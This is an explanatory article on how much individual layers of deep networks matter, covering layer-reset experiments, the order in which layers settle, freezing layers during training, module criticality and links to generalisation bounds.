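# Which layers of a deep network matter: resetting layers, the order in which they settle, and freezing them during training

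## Layers, training and three ways a layer can matter

A deep neural network is a function built as a stack of layers. Each layer takes numbers from the layer below and computes new ones for the layer above. The lowest layer reads the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the highest gives the answer, such as the name of the object in it. Training adjusts every layer towards a single goal, but the layers do not end up contributing equally. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset one layer at a time in trained image classifiers to the random weights it had before training. In the plainer designs, resetting a layer near the input ruined the predictions, while resetting one near the output made little difference. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared layers at successive moments of training and found that the lower ones broadly reach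 their final form first. They proposed saving computing time by freezing lower layers partway through training, which means no longer updating their weights while the rest of the network continues to train.

These results answer different questions, though they are easy to merge into the single claim that lower layers matter most and settle early. Understanding the difference requires some idea of what a layer computes and how training changes it.

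### What a layer computes

A layer consists of units, or neurons. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b, where the a's are those outputs, the w's are the unit's weights and b is a constant, the bias. (The word "weights" usually covers the biases too.) *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) calls z the unit's score. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the score and passes the result, its activation, to the layer above. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive scores unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute nothing that one layer could not, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

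The lower layers of image networks typically respond to edges, corners and textures. According to *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025), they can learn these features quickly and often do not need updating throughout training.

### How training changes the layers

A network starts with random weights. Zhang and colleagues drew each layer's starting values from a distribution that depends on the type of layer and on how many connections run into and out of it. Bad starting values can stall learning in a deep network. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, avoided this by first training an 11-layer network and copying seven of its layers into their deeper networks. They later found that a better method of choosing random weights made this step unnecessary.

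Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, scales the step.

Finding the gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass runs examples from the bottom layer to the top and computes the loss. The backward pass works from the top down and gives every unit an error term δ, the sensitivity of the loss to that unit's score. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a unit's δ as a weighted sum of the δ's in the layer above, multiplied by the slope of the activation function at the unit's own score. The gradient for the weight that joins unit k to unit j in the next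 layer is δⱼ · aₖ, the error term of unit j times the activation of unit k. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams established this method, backpropagation, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). It made the amount of computation in a training step proportional to the amount needed to compute the network's output.

How far a layer moves during training depends on its neighbours as well as on itself, because δ comes from above and a from below. A small movement therefore doesn't show that the layer is unimportant. The backward pass reaches the lowest layers last, so freezing them saves computation by letting the pass stop before it gets to them. Freezing a middle layer saves less, because the error still has to travel through it to any layers still training below.

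In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Simonyan and Zisserman used batches of 256 from about 1.3 million photographs, so an epoch took about 5,000 steps, and they stopped after 74 epochs. Zhang and colleagues mostly trained for 100 epochs and saved a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights, at each one. Their checkpoint 0 holds the random weights from before training, which are needed to reset a layer to its exact starting state.

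Training error is the share of mistakes a network makes on the examples used to set its weights. Test error is the share it makes on examples kept out of training. In the training loop of *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), for instance, the program computes the loss on the test points at every epoch but never uses it to update the weights. A network generalises when it does well on examples it was not trained on. Test error can be much higher than training error because a large network can memorise its training examples. It can even fit training images with random labels, where there is no general rule to learn.

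### Four kinds of network

In a fully connected network, every unit receives every output of the layer below. One of the small networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has three layers of 256 units and a final layer with one output per class. For images of 28 by 28 pixels, it has about 335,000 weights, roughly 60% of them in the first layer.

Convolutional networks need fewer weights to process images. Each unit receives input from only a small patch, and the same small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the whole image. Simonyan and Zisserman's design, known as VGG after their research group in Oxford, stacks filters of 3 by 3 pixels. Five pooling steps each halve the height and width of the image, and three fully connected layers come at the end. The versions have between 11 and 19 layers with weights. Because filters are shared across positions, the early layers have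 few weights. The first layer has 1,728, while the first fully connected layer has about 103 million out of a total of 133 to 144 million. Half of the layers can therefore hold far more or far less than half of the weights.

Adding more layers to a plain stack eventually makes it perform worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one had a higher error on held-out photographs, 28.54% against 27.94%. Its training error was higher too, so memorisation was not the cause. In principle the deeper network could have done as well as the shallower one, by having the same layers plus extra ones that passed their input on unchanged. Their remedy was the residual network, or ResNet, in which a block of two or three layers outputs F(x) + x, where x is the block's input and F(x) is what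 its layers compute. The layers then only have to learn a correction to x, and if F(x) = 0 the block passes its input on unchanged. With this change the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, lower than the 18-layer one's, and the team went on to train networks of 152 layers. Most ResNets group their blocks into four stages. The image shrinks between stages, so the first block of a later stage has to convert x to the new shape before adding it. The shortcut that carries x past the layers matters for experiments on layers because x still gets through when damage to a block's weights spoils F(x).

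*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the basis of modern language models. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. A basic transformer layer has two parts. Self-attention gives each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Each part has a residual connection around it, an idea that *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) traces to the ResNet.

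The word "layer" can refer to different amounts of a network. In a transformer, a layer contains several large tables of weights. Zhang and colleagues reset whole residual blocks, whereas Gavrikov, Agnihotri and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?*, reset the individual convolutions inside them. A result for whole blocks may not hold for individual convolutions, or vice versa.

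### The standard image collections

Most of the experiments on image networks use one of four datasets. The easiest is MNIST, from *The MNIST Database* by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10, by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images and the same image size but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images.

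ImageNet is much larger, with over 14 million labelled images in the full collection. In this literature, "ImageNet" usually means the 1,000-category subset described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The 2012 edition has 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers commonly use as the test set. Random guessing gives an error of 90% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 99% on CIFAR-100 and 99.9% on ImageNet. These are the baselines for judging results in which a reset "destroys" a network.

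### Need, change and the value of more training

*Does the network need this layer's trained values?* This question applies to a finished network, and the direct way to answer it is to remove those values, leave the other layers unchanged and measure the error again.

*Is the layer still changing?* To answer this at a given point in training, researchers can track the layer's weights or, as Raghu and colleagues did, its outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The two measures can give different answers, because a layer whose weights have stopped changing will still produce new outputs if a layer below it is changing.

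*Is the layer worth training further?* Answering this means comparing what happens if the layer keeps learning with what happens if it is frozen while the other layers continue training. The answer depends on how well the other layers can compensate and how much computation freezing would save.

The answers can differ. Suppose a three-layer network sorts pictures into ten classes and reaches a test error of 8% after 100 epochs. Someone measures how far each layer's weights moved in total, relative to their starting size, and whether the layer was still changing after epoch 20. They then reset each layer in the finished network, and repeat the training with one layer frozen at epoch 20.

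| Layer | Total movement | After epoch 20 | Error after reset | Final error if frozen at epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 4% | steady | 90% | 8% |
| Middle | 60% | still changing | 9% | 8% |
| Upper | 10% | changing very slightly | 70% | 14% |

The lower layer moved little and settled early, but the network is useless without what that layer learned, because a small change in a weight can have a large effect. Suppose training moves one of its weights from 0.50 to 0.52, and a unit above it computes 100 × (activation − 0.51). For an input of 1, that unit's score is +1. If the weight is reset to 0.50, the score becomes −1, which a ReLU turns into zero. Freezing the same layer at epoch 20 is harmless because by then it has the values the network needs. The middle layer moved a lot, but the network can do without that movement. The upper layer hardly changes from one epoch to the next,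 but freezing it lowers accuracy by six points.

In real networks, layers that move little from their starting weights during training tend to survive a reset, but the link is too loose to infer one from the other. Zhang and colleagues found no obvious link between how far a layer had moved and the damage from resetting it in a fully connected network on MNIST. In a 16-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, the result depended on how they measured distance. The upper layers, which survived a reset, had moved less on average, but some of their individual weights had moved a long way. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2022), the journal version, reports that layers which survive a reset often hardly change during training.

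Two studies together provide the nearest real counterpart to the invented lower layer. Gavrikov and colleagues examined fifty ResNet-50 networks trained on the same data by different methods. The first convolution and the final classifier were critical in all of them, while the need for most other layers varied with the training method. Raghu and colleagues, working with smaller images, found that layers near the input settle early. The two studies measured different networks, so the match is only suggestive.

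In the deep networks of *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026), the deeper layers were still needed to reduce the loss, even though their steps were 200 to 3,800 times smaller than the first layer's, which made them look finished. Freezing them in the middle of a run made a falling loss go flat, and unfreezing them made a flat loss start to fall. The first layer kept learning useful features in both cases. A single trainable layer was enough to remove the plateau if it was directly above the first layer, but not if it was next to the output.

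Training a layer may have been worthwhile even if the network tolerates having that layer reset afterwards. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured an error of 34.74%. Resetting a single block, other than the first of each stage, raised the error to 38.54% on average. Holding all those blocks at their random starting values throughout training raised it to 44.36%, which was worse than the 41.50% they got by leaving the blocks out altogether. Part of the gap between the reset and frozen results arises because they reset only one block at a time but froze many together. A 152-layer network on CIFAR-10, which is an easier task, lost very little either way. Its error was 8.54% when intact, 8.74% on average after resetting one block, and 9.17% when the blocks were frozen throughout training.

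## Testing a layer by resetting it to its starting values

Once a network has finished training, a researcher can erase what one layer learned and measure how much worse the network gets. Zhang and colleagues do this with the checkpoints they saved along the way. Number the layers 1 to n from the bottom, and write θₖ(t) for the weights of layer k after epoch t, with T for the last epoch. The test overwrites the weights of layer k with their values from checkpoint 0 and leaves every other layer trained:

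(θ₁(T), …, θₖ₋₁(T), θₖ(0), θₖ₊₁(T), …, θₙ(T))

They run the test images through this hybrid network and record its error. Then they restore the trained weights and repeat the swap with the next layer. They never retrain the hybrid, so the other layers can't adapt to the change.

The swap works with weights from any checkpoint. If a network trained for 100 epochs does just as well with layer k's weights from epoch 5, it does not depend on anything that layer learned in the last 95 epochs. Repeating the measurement for every layer and epoch gives a grid with one row per layer and one column per epoch. A four-layer network trained for 100 epochs needs 400 measurements. Each is a single pass over the test images, which takes little compute compared with training.

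Re-randomisation is a harsher version of the test. It replaces the layer's weights with a fresh random draw from the distribution that supplied the original starting values. Neither set of random values contains anything learned from the training images, but they can give different results because the other layers adjusted throughout training to a layer that started from one particular draw. Suppose unit 17 of a random layer happens to respond strongly to images with a dark upper half. The layer above can learn to use unit 17 to detect such images even if unit 17's own weights hardly improve. A reset leaves unit 17 responding much as before, whereas a fresh draw gives it an unrelated response that the weights above it were not trained to use.

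A layer is robust if resetting it barely lowers accuracy and critical if resetting it does serious damage. Zhang and colleagues call the robust layers "ambient" in their 2019 preprint and "robust" in the 2022 journal version, where they describe the error after a critical layer is reset as close to random guessing. They set no numerical threshold between the two types, arguing in the preprint that the contrast between layers is sharp enough not to need one. That description fits their small networks, but it fits some larger ones less well, because the damage there ranges from slight to severe, with many layers in between.

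For training they used gradient descent with momentum, which adds to each step a fixed share (here 0.9) of the step before. They cut the learning rate to a fifth of its value at epochs 30, 60 and 90. In most experiments they left out weight decay and batch normalisation, which are both standard. Weight decay pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at every step, and batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread over the current batch of images. Both can change weights or outputs for reasons that have little to do with what a layer needs to learn, so leaving them out makes a reset easier to interpret, but it also makes the networks less accurate. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without them had an error of 34.8%, against 25.0% with both. Because the main results come from networks less accurate than people would normally choose to use, the experiments that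 restore the two techniques deserve close attention.

### Width and task difficulty

The clearest case is the small fully connected network on MNIST, with three layers of 256 units and a final classifier. Resetting the first layer badly damages accuracy, but resetting any one of the other three makes little difference. Re-randomising any one of the four layers, which gives it newly drawn random values, reduces the network to guessing. So the network can do without the upper layers' trained values as long as those layers have the particular random values they started from, or something close to them.

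Zhang and colleagues doubted that the lower layers are more sensitive to resetting because gradients grow as they travel down through the network. Larger gradients would give the lower layers bigger updates, so resetting them would undo more training. But sensitivity should then fall gradually from the bottom layer to the top, and they found a sudden drop after the first layer.

They then varied the network's width. For each width, they reset each layer above the first, one at a time, and averaged the damage. They repeated the whole experiment five times with different random starting values. Resets did less damage in wider networks. They suggest that a narrow network needs every layer to learn something, while in a wide one the bottom layer can do the learning and the rest can serve as random projections, which mix their inputs in arbitrary proportions. If the layer is wide enough, most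 of the information about the image survives the mixing, and trained layers can still use it.

These results are also related to the mathematical theory of extremely wide networks, in which each weight barely changes during training because small changes to many weights add up. Resetting a layer that has hardly moved hardly changes it. But the theory alone does not explain the results, because at realistic widths the layers of one network behave very differently from each other.

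On CIFAR-10, the same fully connected designs also became more robust with width, but the effect was weaker. CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST but has the same number of classes and nearly as many training images, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that more of the layers have to learn when the task is harder. However, the tasks also differ in input size, which changes the size of the first layer. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and an MNIST image of 784.

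Speech recognition models provide a better test of width. In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021) applied both replacements to the Conformer, a transformer with added convolutions that turns recorded speech into text. Their three models had 10, 31 and 119 million weights but almost the same number of main layers (16, 16 and 17), so nearly all the extra weights came from making the layers larger. The larger models had more robust layers and were more consistent between training runs. In all five runs of the largest model, the word error rate stayed close to normal when several of the layers were given fresh random weights.

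### VGG and residual networks

VGG networks on CIFAR-10 follow the pattern of the small networks, except that more of their lower layers are critical.

In ResNets, the critical layers are spread through the network. Zhang and colleagues suggest thinking of each of the four stages as a small network whose lower layers are sensitive to resetting and whose higher layers are robust. The first block of a stage is often the critical one, probably because its shortcut has its own weights. Resetting that block disrupts both the shortcut and the layers it bypasses, so no path carries the block's input through intact.

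The fifty ResNet-50s of Gavrikov and colleagues support this. The convolution on the shortcut into the first stage was critical in all of them. The corresponding convolutions in later stages were often critical too, depending on how the network was trained.

Shortcuts also change the effect of re-randomisation. In the fully connected network, giving any layer fresh random weights ruined performance. In the ResNets, blocks that could be safely reset could also be safely re-randomised, probably because the shortcut carries most of the signal. The final classifier, which has no shortcut around it, could be safely reset but not re-randomised.

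This probably explains why the two studies appear to conflict. Gavrikov and colleagues found the final classifier critical in all fifty networks, whereas Zhang and colleagues list it among the layers that can be robust to a reset. Gavrikov's team used networks that other people had trained, and replaced weights with new random values instead of the original starting values. The classifier is critical in both studies when its weights are replaced with new random values.

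Task difficulty also matters in ResNets. Many blocks that were robust in a network trained on CIFAR-10 became sensitive when the same design was trained on ImageNet, especially in smaller networks such as the 18-layer ResNet. ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in number of classes, number of training images and image size, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### Resetting several layers at once

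Layers that can each be reset to their starting values without harm usually can't all be reset together. Zhang and colleagues trained a fully connected network with five layers of 256 units and a classifier on MNIST. Every layer above the first was robust when reset alone, but the network failed when they reset all of those layers together. Resetting two layers out of every three went slightly better. The network kept working only when they reset every other layer, which left about half its layers at their random starting values.

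They repeated the experiment with ResNets on CIFAR-10, resetting every block except the first of each stage at once. The 18-layer network, which has only four such blocks, still performed fairly well. Deeper networks, which have more of them (46 in the 152-layer network), did not. For ResNet-50, resetting only blocks in the first and last stages gave slightly better results, and resetting alternate blocks gave a larger improvement.

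Zhang and colleagues do not test why resetting alternate layers works. A plausible explanation is that each reset disturbs the numbers passed upwards, and a trained layer can absorb a small disturbance from below. When resets alternate, a trained layer follows each reset layer and can absorb its disturbance, whereas the disturbances would accumulate over a long run of resets. Redundancy may also play a part, since a network in which two layers have learned to make similar corrections can lose either of them but not both.

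Another of their experiments shows how much spacing helps. They built a network of four stages with four blocks each, all with plain shortcuts. Each time it classified an image, the network replaced one randomly chosen block in each stage with one of four stored sets of random weights. A quarter of the blocks were therefore random for each image, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 90.08% to 88.24%.

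The purpose was to defend the network against adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly so that a network misclassifies it. These attacks are harder to carry out when the network keeps changing. Accuracy rose from 8.45% to 69.09% under a weak attack, but only from zero to 5.60% under a strong one. Zhang and colleagues expect that an attack designed for randomised networks could break the defence completely.

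### Freezing or removing the blocks from the start

A joint reset surprises a network that trained with all its layers working. Networks that train with all but the first block of each stage frozen or missing from the start face no such surprise. Zhang and colleagues measured the following test errors, in per cent, which include the two cases mentioned earlier:

| Images | Network | Intact | One block reset, average | Blocks frozen throughout | Blocks removed |
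|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

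The ± figures are standard deviations across blocks. For the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, resetting a block lowers accuracy by 3.8 points on average, but the standard deviation is 5.4, so some blocks must cause a much larger drop. Individual blocks matter less as networks get deeper. On ImageNet, the average drop shrinks from 3.8 points at 50 layers to 1.1 at 101 and 0.7 at 152.

The values in the last column repeat because removing the blocks turns all three designs into the same small network, with one block per stage. On CIFAR-10, this network performs within a point of the full ones. Most of the blocks contributed little there, so it makes sense that resetting them does little harm. On ImageNet, removing the blocks worsens performance by 7 to 10 points, which shows that blocks that seemed dispensable one at a time were useful together.

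Freezing does much less damage than a joint reset of the same blocks after training, because the remaining layers can learn to work with the random ones. In the two deeper networks on ImageNet, keeping the random blocks gives a lower error than leaving them out. ResNet-152 has an error of 35.75% with 46 frozen blocks and 41.50% without them. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that random projections followed by a nonlinear function are necessary to maintain accuracy on the harder task.

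The ResNet-50 does not fit that conclusion, because on both sets of images it did worse with its blocks frozen than with them removed. It is unclear why twelve random blocks should hurt when 46 help. The table gives no spread for the frozen and removed networks, so we can't tell how much these errors would change with another random start. The safest reading is that frozen random layers sometimes help a deep network on a hard task.

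### What batch normalisation changes

Almost all ResNets in practical use include batch normalisation, which complicates a reset. During training, batch normalisation uses the average and spread of the current batch. It also keeps running averages of these statistics, which the finished network uses to classify new images. If an experimenter resets a layer's weights but keeps the stored statistics, they describe outputs that the layer no longer produces. Resetting the statistics as well does not solve the problem, because their starting values are placeholders from before any image passed through the network. Either way, some of the damage may come from wrongly scaled signals rather than lost learning. Gavrikov and colleagues left the normalisation layers unchanged for this reason.

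When Zhang and colleagues added batch normalisation and weight decay, they still found pronounced differences between robust and critical layers. Strangely, for many layers in the ResNet-50, resetting the layer to its values after one epoch of training (checkpoint 1) did more damage than resetting it to its starting values (checkpoint 0).

With batch normalisation, a layer can pass the reset test at epoch 0, fail at epoch 1 and pass again later. The researchers suspect that the first epoch causes large changes in the weights or statistics and that later training gradually undoes them. There is some evidence for this on CIFAR-10, where a few layers' weights were further from their starting values after one epoch than at the end of training. On ImageNet the connection was less clear. Whatever the cause, the earliest checkpoint at which a reset is harmless does not reliably show when a layer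 had learned enough.

The effect was stronger for the Conformers. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation made the models less robust to both kinds of replacement, and that group normalisation largely avoided the problem. Group normalisation averages over groups of units within each example, so it has no stored statistics to go out of date. This is consistent with outdated statistics causing part of the damage, but the experiment compared only final results and did not isolate the cause.

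### Other networks and other tasks

Resetting a whole block doesn't show which part of it mattered. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, reset each convolution of an 18-layer ResNet separately. Resetting most of them made little difference, but one, the second convolution in the first block of the second stage, was clearly critical. Training error, test error and training loss followed a similar pattern, so the damage was not specific to unfamiliar images.

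They also checked whether the result depended on the training method. The pattern was similar when they replaced standard gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, and when, in a separate experiment, they replaced the usual starting values with Fixup, a scheme designed for residual networks.

Chatterji and colleagues tested whether either of two properties of the weights could identify critical layers without the effort of a reset. One was the spectrum of a layer's weight matrix, which describes how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. The other was the largest stretch produced by the change in the weights since the start of training. Neither separated critical from non-critical convolutions. The researchers then developed module criticality, a graded score based on moving the weights part of the way back to their starting values.

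Zhou and colleagues found that in Conformers, unlike in VGG, the higher layers were more likely to be critical. The finding that lower layers are critical therefore applies to certain image networks, not to every deep network. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the re-randomisation test during training, robust layers were scattered through the model early on, and the division between robust and critical layers became distinct only later.

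Zhou and colleagues also found a practical use for the ranking. Phones that train a speech model on their own data have limited memory, so one option is for each phone to train a version with some of the weights left out. Leaving out half the weights in the four most critical layers gave a word error rate of 7.3, while leaving out half in the four most robust layers gave 6.6, even though this removed slightly more weights in total. Spreading the cuts evenly over all layers also gave 6.6 but saved slightly less memory. The reset test had therefore identified layers that could be trained with fewer weights, although it doesn't measure this directly.

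In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) applied the test to reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Their networks controlled simulated robot arms that had to reach a target seen through a camera. They measured the share of targets the arm reached in time, rather than classification error. Some agents trained in a simulator with fixed colours and textures, while others trained with colours and textures that changed at every step, which was meant to prepare them for the real world.

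This variation is useful because the networks had similar capacity and only the task changed, whereas between MNIST and CIFAR-10 the size of the input changed too. Dai and colleagues concluded that agents trained with changing visuals needed more capacity for learning representations, the internal features a network computes from its input. This agrees with the image results, where networks trained on harder tasks had fewer robust layers.

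### How the test can mislead

A reset can harm a network even when it erases nothing valuable. If we multiply all the weights and biases of a ReLU layer by ten and divide the weights of the layer above by ten, the network computes exactly what it did before, because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by ten also multiplies its output by ten. But if we then reset the lower layer to its original starting values, its outputs are ten times too small for the layer above, and the network may fail. Two networks that give identical answers to every image can therefore give different results in the reset test. The test measures how well the rest of the network works with the layer's starting values, which depends on scale as well as on what the layer learned.

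Test accuracy can also stay the same after a reset even though the network misclassifies different images. Gavrikov and colleagues compared the network's list of class probabilities before and after each replacement, using the angle between the two lists, and averaged the result over 10,000 images. A score near 0% means the outputs barely changed, and one near 100% means they changed almost completely. This score detects changes that accuracy misses, but it also counts unimportant ones, such as a network becoming less confident in answers that remain correct. The two measures can rank the same layers differently.

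A single test doesn't show how much the result of replacing a layer depends on the random values drawn. Gavrikov and colleagues repeated each replacement with three random draws, and for a few layers in some networks the standard error reached 45 percentage points. One draw might barely affect such a network, while another might severely damage it. Resetting a layer to checkpoint 0 avoids this problem for any given network, because the network has only one set of starting values, but another training run would begin from different ones.

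The training method can matter as much as the architecture. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the robust layers can usually be identified from the architecture alone. But Gavrikov and colleagues tested fifty networks with the same architecture and found no layer that was robust in all of them. One 3 by 3 convolution in the third stage had an average score of 36%, but it scored 95% in a network trained with PixMix, a method that blends photographs with abstract patterns.

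Some training methods changed the whole pattern. Training on adversarially altered images made layers more critical on average, mainly in the first two stages, and the effect grew with the size of the alterations. Three methods that learn first from unlabelled images made layers in the upper stages less critical, and many of these could take random weights. SimCLRv2, a fourth method of this kind, left no such layers. Chatterji and colleagues' experiments with another optimiser and other starting values are reassuring, but they covered a much narrower range of training conditions.

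The result also depends on how much of the network is reset at once. A convolution can appear critical even when its block as a whole appears robust, because the neighbouring layers still have weights trained to work with its trained outputs. Resetting convolutions individually can therefore reveal differences that resetting the whole block cannot. Gavrikov and colleagues found that 1 by 1 convolutions, which combine the channels at a single position in the image, tended to be more critical than 3 by 3 convolutions, which gather information from neighbouring positions.

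Finally, because the reset test allows no retraining, it can't distinguish a layer that takes a few epochs to relearn from one that takes nearly as long as the original training. Resetting either could reduce the network to guessing. *Scaling shared model governance* (2018) describes an experiment that replaces one layer of a trained network with random values and measures how much further training it takes to recover the original performance. The researchers tested image classifiers on ImageNet and agents that play video games, to find out whether someone who holds only part of a model could rebuild the rest with little training.

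## Grading how much a layer's training matters, and the link to generalisation

Resetting a layer measures the damage from losing everything it learned, but not how much it could lose before the damage starts. It also requires running the network on data. Researchers have looked for measures that take less computation because they use only the weights, and for others that give each layer a graded score.

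### What the weights alone miss

Reset experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Chatterji and colleagues had already cast doubt on the simplest measures of how much a layer's training matters: how far its weights moved, the size of its updates and its spectrum.

Some software tools nevertheless fit a power law to the stretching strengths that make up a layer's spectrum, and treat an exponent between 2 and 6 as a sign of good training. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested this on 100 networks trained on MNIST, each with five layers of 512 units and a classifier. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and the average exponent of every layer was in the recommended range. Replacing one layer at a time then lowered accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

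| Layer replaced | Reset to starting values | Fresh random values |
|---|---|---|
| First | 39.9 | 86.9 |
| Second | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| Third | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| Fourth | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| Fifth | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| Classifier | 7.0 | 86.8 |

The exponents of the replaced layers showed none of these differences, covering similar ranges for critical and robust layers, and for resets and fresh random values. Many networks kept their accuracy with an exponent far above 6, while others dropped to chance accuracy with an exponent of about 5. Six other measures computed from the weights did no better. The team also put fresh random values into the layers of a 34-layer ResNet, a vision transformer and two sizes of the language model GPT-2. The rank correlation between exponent and performance, which would be 1 or −1 for a perfect relationship, was between −0.13 and 0.01.

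Good networks may tend to have exponents in the recommended range partly because of how people choose starting weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that a network's exponent before training helped predict its exponent afterwards. When they kept the exponents at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 throughout training, the networks reached similar accuracy.

Even in these small networks, drops of 1.4, 7 and 40 points don't divide the layers naturally into critical and robust. Resetting the fourth layer had the mildest effect, leaving about 97% of the predictions the same, but it still raised the loss by 0.32.

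Chatterji and colleagues used a similarity score called CKA to compare a network's activations before and after resetting a layer. The activations stayed similar when the layer was robust and became less similar when it was critical, but the similarity declined gradually, so this comparison does not sharply separate the two kinds of layer either.

### Module criticality

Chatterji and colleagues developed a score called module criticality, where a module is one linear operation, such as a single convolution or fully connected layer. The score combines how far a module's weights can move back towards their starting values with how precisely they have to be set along the way.

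The calculation starts by sliding one layer along the straight line between its starting weights θ⁰ and its final weights θᶠ, while every other layer stays trained:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ⁰ + αθᶠ

At α = 1 the layer is fully trained, at α = 0 it is fully reset, and at α = 0.5 each weight is halfway between its trained and reset values. In an 18-layer ResNet, training error and test error both rose steadily as α fell, but much faster for a critical layer than for a robust one.

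The next step adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ to every weight in the layer and averages the training error over many random draws. If the training error is pictured as the height of a landscape, a valley runs from the final weights back towards the starting ones. Reducing α moves the layer along the valley, and the noise pushes it sideways. If the valley is wide, the layer tolerates a lot of noise, so its exact weights matter less.

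The score is the smallest value of

α²‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² / σ²

that keeps the average training error at or below a chosen threshold ε. The term ‖θᶠ − θ⁰‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the layer's weights, and both α and σ must lie between 0 and 1. In the experiments that compare architectures, ε is 10%.

Suppose two layers each moved a squared distance of 100, so distance alone would rate them as equal. If the best combination for the first is α = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, it can go only halfway back and tolerates little noise, and its score is 0.25 × 100 / 0.01 = 2,500. If the best combination for the second is α = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, it can go nine-tenths of the way back with much more noise, and its score is 0.01 × 100 / 0.25 = 4.

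Going back as far as possible doesn't always give the lowest score. If a layer with the same squared distance could reach α = 0.2 only with σ = 0.1, it would score 400 there, but only 100 at α = 0.5 if it could tolerate σ = 0.5 at that point. A layer that can go all the way to α = 0 with some noise scores zero, however far it moved in training.

A network's criticality is the sum of its layers' scores. Calculating it uses only training images, but needs checkpoint 0 and many runs of the network with different values of α and σ. The graded score of Gavrikov and colleagues doesn't need checkpoint 0, but it doesn't measure how much of its training a layer could safely lose.

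### Why robust layers might improve generalisation

If a layer works just as well with its random starting weights, those weights cannot be storing anything about the training images. A network with many such layers may therefore be able to memorise less than its size suggests.

Zhang and colleagues express this idea using a classical type of guarantee, in which the error on new data is at most the training error plus a penalty B(p, n). The penalty grows with the number of weights p and shrinks with the number of training examples n. Suppose a fraction ρ of the weights can return to their starting values while raising the training error by at most ε. Then:

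error of the reset network on new data ≤ training error + ε + B((1 − ρ)p, n)

For the small MNIST network with 335,000 weights, resetting everything above the first layer would leave about 201,000 weights to count. But the guarantee holds only if all those layers are reset together, and layers that are robust individually often fail a joint reset. Resetting alternate layers is safer but removes fewer weights from the count.

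The guarantee also requires choosing the layers before seeing the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing them from the architecture, or making several guesses and accepting a slightly larger penalty. The differences that Gavrikov's team found among networks with the same architecture make choosing from the architecture less dependable. Guarantees based on counting weights are usually vacuous for deep networks anyway, because the penalty is so large that the upper bound on the error exceeds 100%.

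Chatterji and colleagues instead use the PAC-Bayes framework, which compares two probability distributions over a network's weights, a prior and a posterior. The prior must be fixed before anyone sees the training data, but the posterior can depend on that data. The further the posterior is from the prior, the more the training examples may have shaped the network, and the larger the penalty.

The prior is centred on the starting weights, and the posterior on weights moved part of the way back towards them, with noise added. Moving closer to the start reduces the distance between the two centres, and allowing more noise means the weights need less precise information from the training data. Both reduce the penalty, so the score divides squared distance by squared noise.

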